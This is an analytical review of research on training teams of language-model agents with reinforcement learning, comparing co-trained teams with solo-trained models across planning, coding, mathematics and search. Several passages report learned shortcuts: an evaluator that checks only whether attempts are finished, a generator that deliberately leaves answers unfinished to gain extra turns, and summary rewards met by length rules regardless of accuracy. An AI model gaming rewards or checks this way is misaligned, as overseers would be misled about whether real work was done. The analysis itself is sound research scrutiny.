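| Solo-trained models combined in the team | 16 |
| Team trained with plain GRPO | 82 |
| Team trained with AT-GRPO, per-role policies | 96 |
| The same team after a role swap | 6 |

Training the agents separately raises the team's score by 6 points over the untrained team, and training them together raises it 80 points above that. Random variation between training runs can hardly explain the 80-point gap, and the better optimiser cannot explain most of it, since the team trained with plain GRPO already reached 82%.

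According to Zhao and colleagues' reading of the dialogues, the tool user learned to write standard search algorithms, such as breadth-first search, and the planner learned to check the output and issue the moves. Writing a breadth-first search takes no knowledge of one's partner, so it is unclear why the models trained alone failed to learn it.

The solo-trained models may have had no chance to learn to write route-finding programs. The description of the ablation does not make clear whether they could run code during their own training. If they could not, they practised finding routes by hand, and one of them then had to write such programs in the combined team without having practised it. In that case the gap would reflect practice in the role, and adaptation to a partner might contribute nothing. But one of the two solo-trained models is labelled "code agent", which suggests that it did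 write programs. If so, its 14.5% is hard to reconcile with how readily the co-trained tool user learned to write them. Training a tool user alone, with a reward whenever its printed moves reach the goal, would settle the question.

The fall from 96% to 6% after the role swap shows that the two models had specialised. The swapped pair did worse than the untrained team, which scored 10%, so training in one role may have made each model worse at the other. As with any role swap, the drop is not evidence that the models depended on each other. Some of it may come from output format, since one model had learned to write Python and the other to return a list of moves.

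Zhao and colleagues did not try a partner swap, which would test for such dependence. A mixed pair would probably do well on Plan-Path, since the tool user's message is code and a list of moves that any competent planner can read. The gain does not require specialised weights, because a single shared policy with a different prompt for each role also scored 96%.

Stronger-MAS tested a team of solo-trained models on only this task and at only this model size. At 8 billion parameters, the solo-trained model scored 47% on Plan-Path by itself and the untrained team scored 71%, so a team of solo-trained models would probably have started far above 16%. Zeng and colleagues ran this control much more broadly and found little gain from joint training.

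### How much the workflow contributes

For the other tasks, the best available comparison is with the untrained team. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its co-trained teams use per-role policies. LiveCodeBench, APPS and CodeContests are sets of programming problems, and OlympiadBench contains competition mathematics.

| Task | 1.7B: one solo-trained model | 1.7B: untrained team | 1.7B: co-trained team | 8B: one solo-trained model | 8B: untrained team | 8B: co-trained team |
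|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 29.0 | 69.0 | 99.0 | 54.0 | 72.0 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban | 3.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path | 11.0 | 10.0 | 97.0 | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 18.8 | 19.0 | 24.0 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 33.1 |
| APPS | 17.0 | 16.6 | 18.6 | 37.0 | 44.4 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests | 3.0 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 12.1 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 18.3 | 36.6 | 57.0 |
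| AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 23.8 | 35.9 | 35.2 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 56.6 |

On the 2024 AIME, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 18.3% alone, with or without solo training. Using the untrained model in both roles doubles the score to 36.6%, and co-training raises it to 57.0%. Nearly half of the total gain therefore required no training, and some of that half comes from being able to run Python. Co-training added the remaining 20 points or so, equivalent to about six of the 30 problems.

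The abstract of *Stronger-MAS* reports average gains of up to 7.6 points in coding and 17.9 in mathematics. Both figures are for the larger model and compare the co-trained team with one solo-trained model. The average gains over the untrained team are 2.6 and 10.2 points. The abstract also reports that planning scores rose from 14–47% to 96–99.5%. The 99.5% is from Sudoku, but the 14–47% range excludes Sudoku, where the solo-trained model scored 54%.

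Using a larger model reduces the gain from co-training on Plan-Path but increases it on Sokoban. On Plan-Path, the untrained team reaches 10% with the small model and 71% with the large one, so co-training adds 87 points to the first and 25 to the second. On Sokoban, it adds 11.5 points with the small model and 82 with the large one. This is probably because Plan-Path needs little more than a search algorithm, which the large model can often write already and the small one can learn, while Sokoban also requires the planner to translate the tool user's output. In an example from before training, the tool user finds a correct path for the box, but the planner walks that path itself and hits a wall. After training, the planner first goes round behind the box and then pushes it along the path. This is real teamwork, because the planner has learned to use what the tool user supplies, but it could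 have learned this from a frozen tool user.

In the coding example, the tester must write a test for a program that sums certain products of common divisors. One untrained attempt omits the expected output. Another gives the correct value, 77, but labels it in the wrong format, so the checker rejects it. The trained tester gives the same input and the same 77 with the right labels. Training the tester alone could teach this just as easily. Zhao and colleagues also found that pairs needed fewer turns to agree as training went on. They take this as a sign of closer collaboration, but two agents that each make fewer mistakes will also agree sooner.

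Stronger-MAS tested whether the extra turns alone explain the team's lead by having a single model revise its own answer repeatedly. On LiveCodeBench, revision lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 22.8% to 7.8% before training, and the trained version scored 16.8% with revisions and 25.7% without. But the model had no test results or second opinion to respond to, so the experiment does not cover a single model that can run its own code. It also does not cover a vote over several answers. In coding, the team trained for about twice as long, since both ran for 150 steps but each step took about 10 minutes for the team and 5 for the single model.

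Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide a second measurement in *MAS-OPD*. They trained pairs of agents in a similar workflow, in which the two answer independently and revise if they disagree, and averaged the results over five training runs. The next table compares the gain from solo training over an untrained single model with the gain from team training over an untrained team. Each entry averages three coding or three mathematics tests, and both studies used the same tests.

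| Study and model size | Coding: solo training | Coding: team training | Mathematics: solo training | Mathematics: team training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 1.7B | +2.5 | +3.7 | −1.6 | +1.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 8B | +2.0 | +2.6 | +2.2 | +10.2 |
| Zhong and colleagues, 1.7B | +1.0 | +1.6 | +0.4 | +3.6 |
| Zhong and colleagues, 4B | +2.6 | +4.0 | +3.1 | +6.3 |

Training helped the team more than it helped the single model in every row, by about 1 point in coding and 3 to 8 points in mathematics. These differences only roughly indicate the effect of joint training, because it is unclear how much a solo-trained model's improvement would help the team. In mathematics, the team's larger gain could also come from its tool user practising writing Python, which the solo-trained reasoner never does.

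### Shared weights, plain GRPO and seven agents

Zhao and colleagues conclude that separate weights suit tasks with distinct roles, such as coding, and that shared weights can be better where the roles overlap, as in mathematics. The small model's results are consistent with this. With separate weights it gains an average of 2.4 points on the three coding tests (the paper's figure of 3.05 matches the average without APPS), while on OlympiadBench it scores 39.6% with shared weights and 35.2% with separate ones. But the large model does better in mathematics with separate weights, by 7 points on the 2024 AIME and about 5 on the 2025 one, and the two approaches are level on OlympiadBench. The evidence for a general rule is weak, because the AIME differences amount to two problems or fewer and two policies also have twice as many trainable weights as one.

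Plain GRPO made the larger team worse. Its score on CodeContests fell from 17.6% before training to 10.3%, and its scores on the other five coding and mathematics tests fell by about 3 to 4 points. Zhao and colleagues blame the comparison of answers to different prompts. This is plausible, particularly on Sokoban, where plain GRPO reached 30% and AT-GRPO 98%. It cannot fully explain the CodeContests result, because the single model also got worse there after solo training, from 15.8% to 12.1%, and its training only compared answers to the same prompt. Both losses are odd because the training problems also came from CodeContests.

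Stronger-MAS also tests larger teams on the 2024 AIME, with several reasoners and tool users and a judge that picks the final answer. As the team grew to seven agents, including the judge, accuracy rose from 18.2% to 47.7% under AT-GRPO but levelled off at 34.1% under plain GRPO. AT-GRPO evidently works better with larger teams. But the seven agents did worse than the pair described above, which revise their work and scored 57.0% on the same test with the same base model, or 50.0% with shared weights. The comparison includes neither an untrained seven-agent team nor a simple vote over seven answers, so the value of training at that size remains unknown.

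### An untrained team against three trained ones

Zhao and colleagues compared their pairs with three earlier methods, MAPoRL, MARFT and CURE. MAPoRL trains agents to debate. In MARFT, agents with different roles each speak once in a fixed order. CURE trains one model to write both programs and tests. Zhao and colleagues took the scores from the original papers and did not rerun the earlier methods.

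| Base model and test | One untrained model | Earlier trained method | Untrained pair | Co-trained pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 65.0 | 81.0 (MAPoRL) | 84.4 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, mathematics | 76.8 | 78.7 (MARFT) | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CodeContests | 22.8 | 25.9 (CURE) | 30.3 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LiveCodeBench | 26.9 | 31.2 (CURE) | 30.4 | 35.3 |

An untrained pair of agents, a reasoner and a tool user with a Python interpreter, outscored a trained debate method on GSM8K, and untrained pairs also beat the trained method in two of the other three comparisons. On these tasks, access to a tool and a chance to revise helped at least as much as the earlier training. Co-training the pairs then added 2.7 to 4.9 points, much less than their total lead over a single untrained model.

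The borrowed scores make the exact margins unreliable. The untrained Phi-3-mini scores 65.0% on GSM8K in this table, but it scored 82.5% in the TRACER experiments, where the prompt contained eight worked examples. A better prompt can therefore raise the score by more than the gap between MAPoRL and the single model.

### MAGRPO and its successors

A separate line of work trains pairs of agents that divide a piece of writing or a program, usually without seeing each other's output. Its three main studies all compare the trained pair with untrained teams and with a single model of about the pair's combined size. None of them tests small models that were trained alone and then put in the pair's roles.

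The first, Liu and colleagues' MAGRPO study, tested writing as well as coding. Two 1.7-billion-parameter models summarised a Reddit post, one briefly and one in detail. The trained pair earned 94.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 23.2% for the untrained pair and 36.7% for a single untrained model with 4 billion parameters. The reward depended on the relative length and vocabulary of the two summaries, the overlap in their wording, and how many kinds of transition word they used, but not on whether they were accurate. For the full length score, the detailed summary had to be 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the short one, but the pair's prompts did not mention this rule. Much of the improvement came from learning rules like this.

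In coding, the reward included a bonus when the main function called the helper function, and another when it did more than pass on the helper's result. The trained pairs developed several ways of dividing the work. Sometimes the main function handled special cases around the helper, called it repeatedly on parts of the input, or used it to decide between two branches. Often it called the helper but also included a complete second solution in case the helper failed. This makes the program more reliable, but it means one agent has done the whole job while both share the reward.

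The second study, *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), trained the larger, 4-billion-parameter model, which had been untrained in the earlier writing comparison. Solo training raised its score on the summaries from 30.3% to between 91.7% and 94.7%, depending on the method. The MAGRPO pair scored 93.5%, so nearly all of its apparent advantage in quality had come from comparing it with untrained models. The pair was still faster, taking 1.8 seconds per response against about 4, because its two small models wrote at the same time.

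The study's main purpose was to improve on MAGRPO, which follows every branch of a conversation, so the number of samples it needs grows rapidly as turns are added. The new method, CoLLM-CC, trains an additional model, a critic, to predict the team's reward from all the agents' inputs and outputs so far. The critic is needed only during training, so the agents can still work separately afterwards. A variant with a separate critic for each agent was often unstable because no critic had information about why its agent's partner was changing.

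CoLLM-CC passed 75.2% of the tests on the coding problems, compared with 62.5% for the best solo-trained model, which had 7 billion parameters. In Minecraft, two agents had four turns to build given shapes. They scored 68.5% for overlap with a target made of letters, compared with 49.8% for the single model, but scored 52.7% on a house built under attack, compared with the single model's 55.9%. In both domains, the pair received feedback between turns, while the single model had one attempt and no feedback. The higher coding and lettering scores therefore combine the effects of joint training and feedback, and the pair scored lower on the house even with feedback.

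The most recent of the three studies replaces numerical rewards with choices between two attempts at a task. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, used a program that knew the exact reward to make these choices, so the experiment tests learning from preferences under favourable conditions. Pairs that worked separately and learned from comparisons with similar pairs scored below the best trained single model in all four domains:

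| Task | Best trained single model (%) | Best preference-trained pair (%) | CoLLM-CC with exact rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 94.5 | 92.9 | 95.2 |
| Coding | 65.0 | 61.0 | 75.2 |
| Function calls | 56.3 | 22.7 | 53.4 |
| Travel plans without obvious errors | 75.6 | 70.5 | 84.3 |

When the pair trained on exact rewards, it led clearly in coding and travel planning. It trailed slightly on function calls, where the two agents had to split a set of requests without talking to each other. Each agent made about 1.1 calls on that task, compared with 2.5 for the single model. On a stricter travel measure that also checks the budget and the user's wishes, CoLLM-CC and the best single model tied at 25%.

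## Three workflows against single-agent training: a 36-run study

Zhao and colleagues compared a co-trained team with solo-trained models on one task, Plan-Path, at one model size, and the co-trained team led by 80 points. Zeng and colleagues made the same comparison for three workflows, two subjects and three model sizes, and the largest lead for co-training was 9 points. In two of the workflows, solo-trained models placed in every role usually matched or beat the co-trained team. In the third, co-training helped, largely because the team learned to get around a limit on answer length.

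### The workflows and the control

The three workflows are:

- **Evaluator-optimizer.** A generator answers the question, and an evaluator returns a verdict with comments. Any verdict other than "correct" sends the answer back for another try. The generator gets up to three turns in mathematics and two in coding.
- **Voting.** Three voters answer independently, and an aggregator picks one of their answers or combines them.
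- **Orchestrator-workers.** An orchestrator writes a plan, three workers each write a solution, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

The base models were Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues trained each of the three workflows at each size, separately on mathematics and coding, once with a shared policy and once with per-role policies, for a total of 36 runs. Even with per-role policies, the three voters shared one set of weights, as did the three workers. Training changed only small adapters on a frozen base model, and every role received the same reward, 1 if the team's final answer was right and 0 if not. Each response was limited to 5,120 tokens in mathematics and 2,048 in coding.

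For the control, Zeng and colleagues trained one model alone for each subject and size, then put copies of it in every role. This composed team has the same base model, prompts and workflow rules as the co-trained team, so comparing the two is the most direct test of whether joint training adds anything. The composed team is at a slight disadvantage because some of its members were never trained in their roles.

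### Results

All 36 co-trained teams beat their untrained versions, by 3 to 29 points. With per-role policies, for example, the 4-billion-parameter evaluator-optimizer team rose from 48.2% to 75.2% in mathematics. But solo-trained models in the same roles scored 71.9%, so joint training accounts for only about 3 of those 27 points. For every run, the table gives the co-trained team's score minus the score of solo-trained models in the same roles, in percentage points.

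| Workflow and policy | Maths 0.6B | Maths 1.7B | Maths 4B | Code 0.6B | Code 1.7B | Code 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator-optimizer, per-role | +6.7 | +9.1 | +3.3 | +4.0 | +3.1 | −9.0 |
| Evaluator-optimizer, shared | −3.3 | +2.1 | −6.1 | +1.9 | −3.4 | −1.2 |
| Voting, per-role | −3.6 | +0.7 | −2.8 | +0.6 | −0.6 | −3.6 |
| Voting, shared | −3.9 | −3.7 | −11.6 | −0.8 | −2.8 | −6.1 |
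| Orchestrator-workers, per-role | −1.6 | −3.0 | −8.1 | +1.6 | +0.1 | −6.4 |
| Orchestrator-workers, shared | −6.1 | −6.2 | −6.4 | +0.3 | −2.7 | −8.7 |

In voting and orchestrator-workers, 19 of the 24 co-trained teams scored below the control. The other five led by at most 1.6 points, and Zeng and colleagues treat differences of less than about 2 points as ties. Only the evaluator-optimizer with per-role policies clearly beat the control, in mathematics at every size and in coding at the two smaller sizes. The shared-policy version's 2.1-point lead in mathematics disappeared when Zeng and colleagues evaluated the same checkpoint again.

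An even simpler alternative to a voting team is to take three answers from the solo-trained model and have a program pick the most common one. In mathematics, this scored 36.9%, 57.8% and 74.0% at the three sizes, while the best co-trained voting teams scored 28.5%, 50.9% and 68.1%. The composed voting team also did worse than the program (32.1%, 50.2% and 71.0%), so a solo-trained model is a poor aggregator.

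A developer who is free to choose the workflow gains very little from co-training in this study. In mathematics, the best composed team at every size was orchestrator-workers, scoring 37.7%, 58.5% and 76.1%. The best co-trained team was the evaluator-optimizer, scoring 39.5%, 57.6% and 75.2%. Co-training is 1.8 points ahead for the smallest model and about 1 point behind for the other two.

With one seed per run, no single entry in the table is very reliable, but the pattern across 24 voting and orchestrator-workers runs is hard to attribute to chance. The 4-billion-parameter results are the least reliable because eleven of the twelve teams of that size had their last scored checkpoint at step 260 or earlier, while the solo-trained models continued to about step 300. The run behind the 9-point loss in coding stopped at step 160, while its shared-policy counterpart peaked at step 230 with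 38.1%, close to the control's 39.3%. However, a team produces several outputs in each run and the solo model produces one, so fewer steps do not necessarily mean less training. The study also did not match computing effort, used only one model family, trained only adapters, and gave the agents no tools.

### Where the gains come from

A team's score is the accuracy of its solvers' own answers plus whatever the rest of the workflow adds. Training affected these two parts differently in two of the 4-billion-parameter mathematics runs with per-role policies. In voting, it raised the average voter's accuracy from 47% to 58% and the gain from voting from 5 percentage points to 8. In the evaluator-optimizer, first-attempt accuracy fell from 47% to 40%, while the gain from retries rose from 1 point to 35.

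The solvers in every mathematics team ended up less accurate than the model trained alone. Averaged over checkpoints, solvers trailed that model by 9 to 12 points in mathematics and 2 to 4 in coding. A co-trained team can therefore beat a solo-trained model only if its workflow improves accuracy by more than this gap.

The credit assignment problem is part of the reason. In mathematics, 25% of the solver outputs that earned a reward were wrong in voting, 30% in the evaluator-optimizer and 36% in orchestrator-workers. When Zeng and colleagues instead rewarded each voter for its own answer, the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team peaked at 56.0% instead of 50.9%.

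That team also beat its control, which scored 50.2%. Its voters learned in much the same way as solo models, so the lead probably comes from training the aggregator in its role. But the aggregators mostly learned to count votes. At the two smaller sizes, the trained aggregators scored within about half a point of taking the most common answer. When one voter was right and the other two agreed on a wrong answer, the trained 1.7-billion-parameter aggregator with shared weights picked the right answer in 3 of 25 cases, compared with 16 of 56 for the untrained aggregator.

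The synthesizer in orchestrator-workers learned a similar rule. It nearly always returned the workers' most common answer when it wrote only an answer, but it sometimes solved the problem itself when it wrote more. Late in training with per-role policies, on 10% to 16% of the mathematics problems, it gave a correct answer that no worker had found.

### How the evaluator-optimizer learned to retry

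In mathematics, a response that reaches 5,120 tokens is cut off, usually before the model has given an answer. A model working alone cannot continue, but in the evaluator-optimizer workflow a rejection gives the generator another 5,120 tokens, and both roles learned to use this.

The trained evaluator mostly checked whether an attempt was finished and hardly checked whether it was correct. Late in training with per-role policies, the 4-billion-parameter evaluator rejected all 837 wrong first attempts that had hit the limit, but only 1 of the 11 that were finished and wrong. Before training, it had rejected 464 of 692 finished wrong answers, but also 137 of 668 correct ones.

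The generator changed along with it. The share of its first attempts that hit the limit rose from 4% before training to 60% after. The first attempts it finished were right 98% of the time, compared with 83% for the solo-trained model. So it had learned to finish on the first attempt mainly when its answer was likely to be right, and to leave the other problems for later turns. It later solved 60% of the problems on which its first attempt had hit the limit. The retries changed only 2 of 563 correct first answers to wrong ones.

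The smallest team, at 0.6 billion parameters, divided the work differently. 90% of its first attempts hit the limit. Retries rescued 408 problems, and in 344 of them the evaluator produced the correct answer before the generator did, compared with only 34 of 503 rescued problems at 4 billion parameters. The smaller evaluator had in effect become a second solver that passed its answer to the generator.

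The co-trained 4-billion-parameter generator left 60% of its first attempts unfinished, which works only if another turn follows. With a single turn, it scored 40.0%, compared with 66.6% for the solo-trained model. This resembles a convention between generator and evaluator, but whatever grants the extra turn need not be trained. Zeng and colleagues replaced the evaluator with a fixed rule that let the generator continue whenever an attempt hit the length limit, up to three turns in all. They tested the solo-trained model under the same rule, and also with a single response of up to 15,360 tokens, the length of three turns.

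| Mathematics, accuracy in percent | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo-trained model, one response | 31.4 | 49.9 | 66.6 |
| Solo-trained model with the retry rule | 33.3 | 55.9 | 73.3 |
| Solo-trained model, one longer response | 34.6 | 56.4 | 76.3 |
| Co-trained generator with the retry rule | 34.3 | 60.4 | 74.9 |
| Co-trained generator and evaluator | 39.5 | 57.6 | 75.2 |

At the two larger sizes, the rule did as well as the trained evaluator (its 2.8-point lead at 1.7 billion parameters is within the noise). Giving the generator all three turns regardless of the verdict worked just as well. At 0.6 billion parameters, removing the evaluator lowered the score by 5.2 points. Keeping its comments while the rule decided when to retry recovered 3 of those points, as one would expect if the comments often contained the answer.

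Co-training the generator has a clear benefit apart from the retry rule only at 1.7 billion parameters. At that size, under the same retry rule, the co-trained generator scored 4.5 points higher than the solo-trained model, though it also used more turns. At the other sizes, the difference was between 1 and 2 points.

Letting the solo-trained model write one longer response removes most of the co-trained team's advantage at the larger sizes. The team's lead shrinks from 7.6 points to 1.2 at 1.7 billion parameters, and from 8.6 points to a deficit of 1.1 at 4 billion. A substantial lead of 4.9 points remains only at 0.6 billion. The longer responses averaged about 4,000 tokens, roughly half of what the team wrote per problem, so raising the length limit gets the larger models nearly the same result with much less computation.

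These tests also suggest that much of the 9.1-point lead over the control came from the control's weakness. The control scored 48.4%, less than the same solo-trained model answering once, because a model trained only to solve problems did poorly in the evaluator's role. With the retry rule in place of an evaluator, the solo-trained model comes within 1.7 points of the co-trained team. Zeng and colleagues ran the tests only in mathematics, but the 3-to-4-point leads in coding may have the same cause, since 59% of first attempts there also hit the limit.

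### Faults in the training itself

Some of the co-trained teams' weakness comes from the way current software trains them. In nearly every pair of runs, the shared policy learned more slowly than the per-role policies. Zeng and colleagues trace this partly to how the trainer averages the loss, the quantity that each update tries to reduce:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j}\ell_{j,t}.$$

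Here $N$ is the number of outputs, $T_j$ is the number of tokens in output $j$, and $\ell_{j,t}$ is the loss on token $t$ of that output. Every output has the same weight, so a token in a short output counts for more than a token in a long one. In the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team, the aggregator wrote 163 tokens on average and a voter wrote 2,241, so each of the aggregator's tokens had about 14 times the weight of a voter's token.

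The aggregator makes one call in four but supplied 76% to 90% of the gradient (the combined push on the weights), rather than the quarter that equal weight per output would suggest. In the 4-billion-parameter team, it supplied 91% to 96%. Its share is probably so large because the contributions of thousands of tokens partly cancel when averaged, while those of a short answer cancel less. The shared weights were therefore trained mainly on the aggregator's outputs, at the expense of solving problems. In the one voting team measured on coding, where aggregator and voters write outputs of similar length, the aggregator's share was 15% to 33%.

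When Zeng and colleagues reweighted the loss by each role's typical length, the 1.7-billion-parameter team learned about twice as fast. It peaked at 49.2%, close to the 50.9% of per-role policies, but fell to 34.7% by step 300.

Per-role policies decline in a similar way. The 1.7-billion-parameter voting team dropped from 50.9% at step 190 to 40.7% at step 300, and the 4-billion-parameter team dropped from 68.1% at step 100 to 54.9% at step 215. The trainer updates a set of weights once for every 512 outputs. Each training step runs the team 512 times, so the aggregator's weights get one update and the three voters' shared weights get three. Over time the voters' outputs became more random, and the share that hit the length limit rose, from 22% to 47% at 1.7 billion parameters.

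A single model trained alone declined in the same way when Zeng and colleagues gave it three updates per training step, so the decline does not require interaction between agents. When they merged the voters' three updates into one, the team kept improving, reaching 54.2% at step 300 and 60.9% at step 470. They interpret this as delaying the decline rather than preventing it.

The merged run weakens the case against co-trained voting. At step 300, it scored 4 points above the same-structure control, which the original run had only tied. However, it is a single run, and it used three times as many solver outputs per problem as solo training. At step 300 it was also still below the 57.8% reached by taking the most common of three answers from the solo-trained model. It later passed 57.8%, but the solo-trained model had also improved by then, and Zeng and colleagues did not repeat the vote with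 the later version.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, deal with a related fault. Plain GRPO compares every agent's reward with the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of all the runs in a group, but an agent may act in only some of them. If the rewards have mean $\mu_k$ and spread $\sigma_k$ when agent $k$ acts, the average squared size of its advantages is

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

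where it should be 1. Suppose that nine of ten runs succeed, and that the search agent acts once in a successful run and once in the failed one. The group has mean 0.9 and spread 0.3, so the search agent's advantages are +0.33 and −3, and the formula gives about 4.6. The failed search gets a push nine times as strong as the successful one. *Dr. MAS* uses each agent's own mean and spread instead, which turns the two advantages into +1 and −1.

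Per-agent normalisation helped most in a search team of three separately trained 7-billion-parameter models, raising the average score from 28.0% under plain GRPO to 43.8%. Under plain GRPO, the team learned not to call its search agent at all. In Feng and colleagues' seven other comparisons, in search and mathematics, the gain was about 1 to 4.5 points.

With per-agent normalisation, the teams in *Dr. MAS* also beat a single solo-trained model, by 0.4 to 5.7 points, but *Dr. MAS* did not test solo-trained models in the team's roles. Its mathematics team consists of a solver and a verifier that can trigger another round, so part of the team's lead of 3 to 6 points may come from the extra rounds. Zeng and colleagues already used per-agent normalisation in the 36 runs, so it does not prevent the faults found there. The released code for *Dr. MAS* keeps the number of updates equal across models,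 so its teams should avoid the extra steps that caused the voters' decline.

### A theory of when splitting a task helps

Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, work out how many training examples a team needs compared with a single model. They count the examples $n$ that suffice to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable reward with high probability. In their model of a team, $K$ agents write consecutive segments of one output, and each segment has its own reward. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their bounds are

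$$n_{\text{single}}\sim\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{independent}}\sim\frac{\max_i d_i}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{dependent}}\sim\frac{K^2\sum_i d_i}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of trainable parameters in the single model and $d_i$ the number in agent $i$. The segments are independent if the reward for each depends only on that segment, and dependent if it also depends on what came before.

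Three agents that each have a third of the single model's parameters need a third as many examples as the single model if their segments are independent. If the segments are dependent, they need nine times as many, because early errors can carry over to later agents, so the bound requires three times the accuracy from each.

A designer can also treat dependent segments as independent and accept some error in the rewards. If that error is at most $\alpha$, the required accuracy tightens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon-2\alpha$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.02$, the split still helps if the largest agent has at most about 36% of the single model's parameters. At $\alpha=0.05$, $\varepsilon-2\alpha$ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

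Su and Wu checked the predictions on simulated data and on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Teams learned faster when the task was a series of unrelated questions, but more slowly when one agent did the thinking and the next did the solving.

The roles in the 36 runs depend on one another, and each role's adapter is as large as the solo model's. The dependent bound therefore favours solo training, which is consistent with the voting and orchestrator-workers results. This is only weak support for the theory, because the formulas are upper limits on the number of examples needed, and a method with a higher limit may not need more in practice. The theory also assumes that each agent is rewarded for its own segment, so it leaves out the credit assignment problem that held back the solvers. That assumption doesn't fit voters and workers, who each attempt the whole problem.

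The evaluator-optimizer falls outside the theory for a different reason. The bounds concern how quickly a learner approaches its best possible result, but the retries raise that best result by allowing more text. Plan-Path is harder to reconcile with the bounds because its planner depends heavily on the tool user, yet the pair learned the task almost perfectly. Solo training barely worked in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

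### Why Plan-Path came out so differently

The best explanation for the conflict is how much of the team's work the solo-trained models had already practised. In mathematics, solo training added 20 to 24 points to a model's accuracy at solving problems, which is also the job of voters, workers and generators. Joint training could improve only the remaining work of choosing, combining and retrying.

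On Plan-Path, both solo-trained models stayed below 15%, so the team combining them had little skill to start with. Its planner also had to decide whether to adopt or correct the tool user's moves, which it had never practised when training alone.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. Competition mathematics has no equivalent of the short search program that solves every Plan-Path puzzle. Retrying, the most useful trick the co-trained teams found in mathematics, raised a solo-trained model's score by 2 to 7 points.

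Differences in reward probably matter less. Rewarding each voter for its own answer raised the score of Zeng and colleagues' voting team by 5 points, and removing the detailed rewards lowered the larger Plan-Path team's score by only 4.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that joint training can help when roles respond to each other over several turns. Plan-Path and the evaluator-optimizer both fit that description. But at the two larger sizes, replacing the trained evaluator with a fixed rule caused no measurable loss, so the benefit there did not require two trained partners responding to each other. The solo-trained model mainly lacked the chance to continue, and most of the lead over it disappeared once it had that chance.

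Plan-Path still lacks a comparison with a tool user trained alone. Such a tool user would probably close most of the 80-point gap, but if it scored near the composed team's 16%, Plan-Path would be much stronger evidence for joint training than anything in the 36 runs.

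## Search teams: M-GRPO and DAC

Answering a hard question from the web can take dozens of searches, which soon return more text than a model can handle at once. A search team splits the work between an agent that gathers information and another that uses only what the first passes on. Several experiments on such teams compare training every member with training one member while its partners stay frozen. The 36 runs on mathematics and coding did not include this comparison.

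### M-GRPO's lead agent and sub-agent

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, trained a lead agent that plans, hands out search tasks and writes the final answer. A sub-agent carries out each task by searching the web and opening pages, then reports its findings. The lead also has a reasoning tool for logic problems. Each agent has its own weights, and both start from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token.

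Each run produces one record from the lead agent, but the number of sub-agent records depends on how often the lead calls a sub-agent. To keep batches the same size, M-GRPO, an extension of GRPO, fixes the number of sub-agent calls per run at a value high enough to cover about 99% of runs, which was eight in the experiments. The trainer duplicates randomly chosen calls in runs with fewer than eight and drops calls at random from runs with more. A run with two calls therefore supplies two originals and six copies, and counts as much as a run with eight different calls, although the copies add no new information.

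The trainer then compares each sub-agent record with the average for all eight runs on the question. But the lead assigns different tasks across these records, so a sub-agent can score above average just because its task was easy. Zhao and colleagues designed AT-GRPO to avoid this same fault.

The lead's reward is 0.1 for a valid format plus 0.9 for a correct answer. The sub-agent's reward is 0.1 for a valid format, 0.4 if the lead's answer is correct, and up to 0.5 for the quality of its own work, as scored by a language model. Either agent gets zero for an invalid format. The separate quality score reduces the credit assignment problem but doesn't remove it. If the score runs from 0 to 1, a perfect report in a failed run earns 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, the same as a poor report scored 0.2 in a successful run (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1).

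The two models train on separate groups of 32 graphics processors. The lead's server writes its rewards to a shared database, and the sub-agent's server reads them to compute its own. Each server updates only its own model, so the two exchange rewards and text but no gradients. An earlier version without the copying and dropping earned lower training rewards, but it also trained on outputs from outdated versions of the models, so the difference can't be attributed to the copying and dropping alone.

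### Training the lead alone or the whole team

According to Zhang, training only the lead is the cheapest and most common approach, and the much larger Kimi K2.5 also kept its sub-agents frozen. Hong and colleagues tested whether updating the sub-agent as well improves results. They first trained the team on simple questions, which mainly taught the output format. From that checkpoint, they trained two versions on harder questions, one updating both agents and the other only the lead. They also trained a single agent with the same search tools separately in two stages.

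The co-trained team scored higher than the lead-only team throughout the second stage on three benchmarks: GAIA (general assistant tasks), XBench-DeepSearch (open-ended research) and WebWalkerQA (finding information by navigating websites). Hong and colleagues published these scores only as curves. Each point averages three test runs, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs.

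The evidence that the teams outperform a single agent is weaker. The benchmark plots, which The Decoder reproduced in its article on the work, show only the two teams. In a plot of training rewards that includes the single agent, the co-trained team is highest, the lead-only team second and the single agent last. AQ-MedAI's *MrlX*, an earlier account of the project, says that the single agent in its own reward plot had a slightly different configuration and so started from a different reward.

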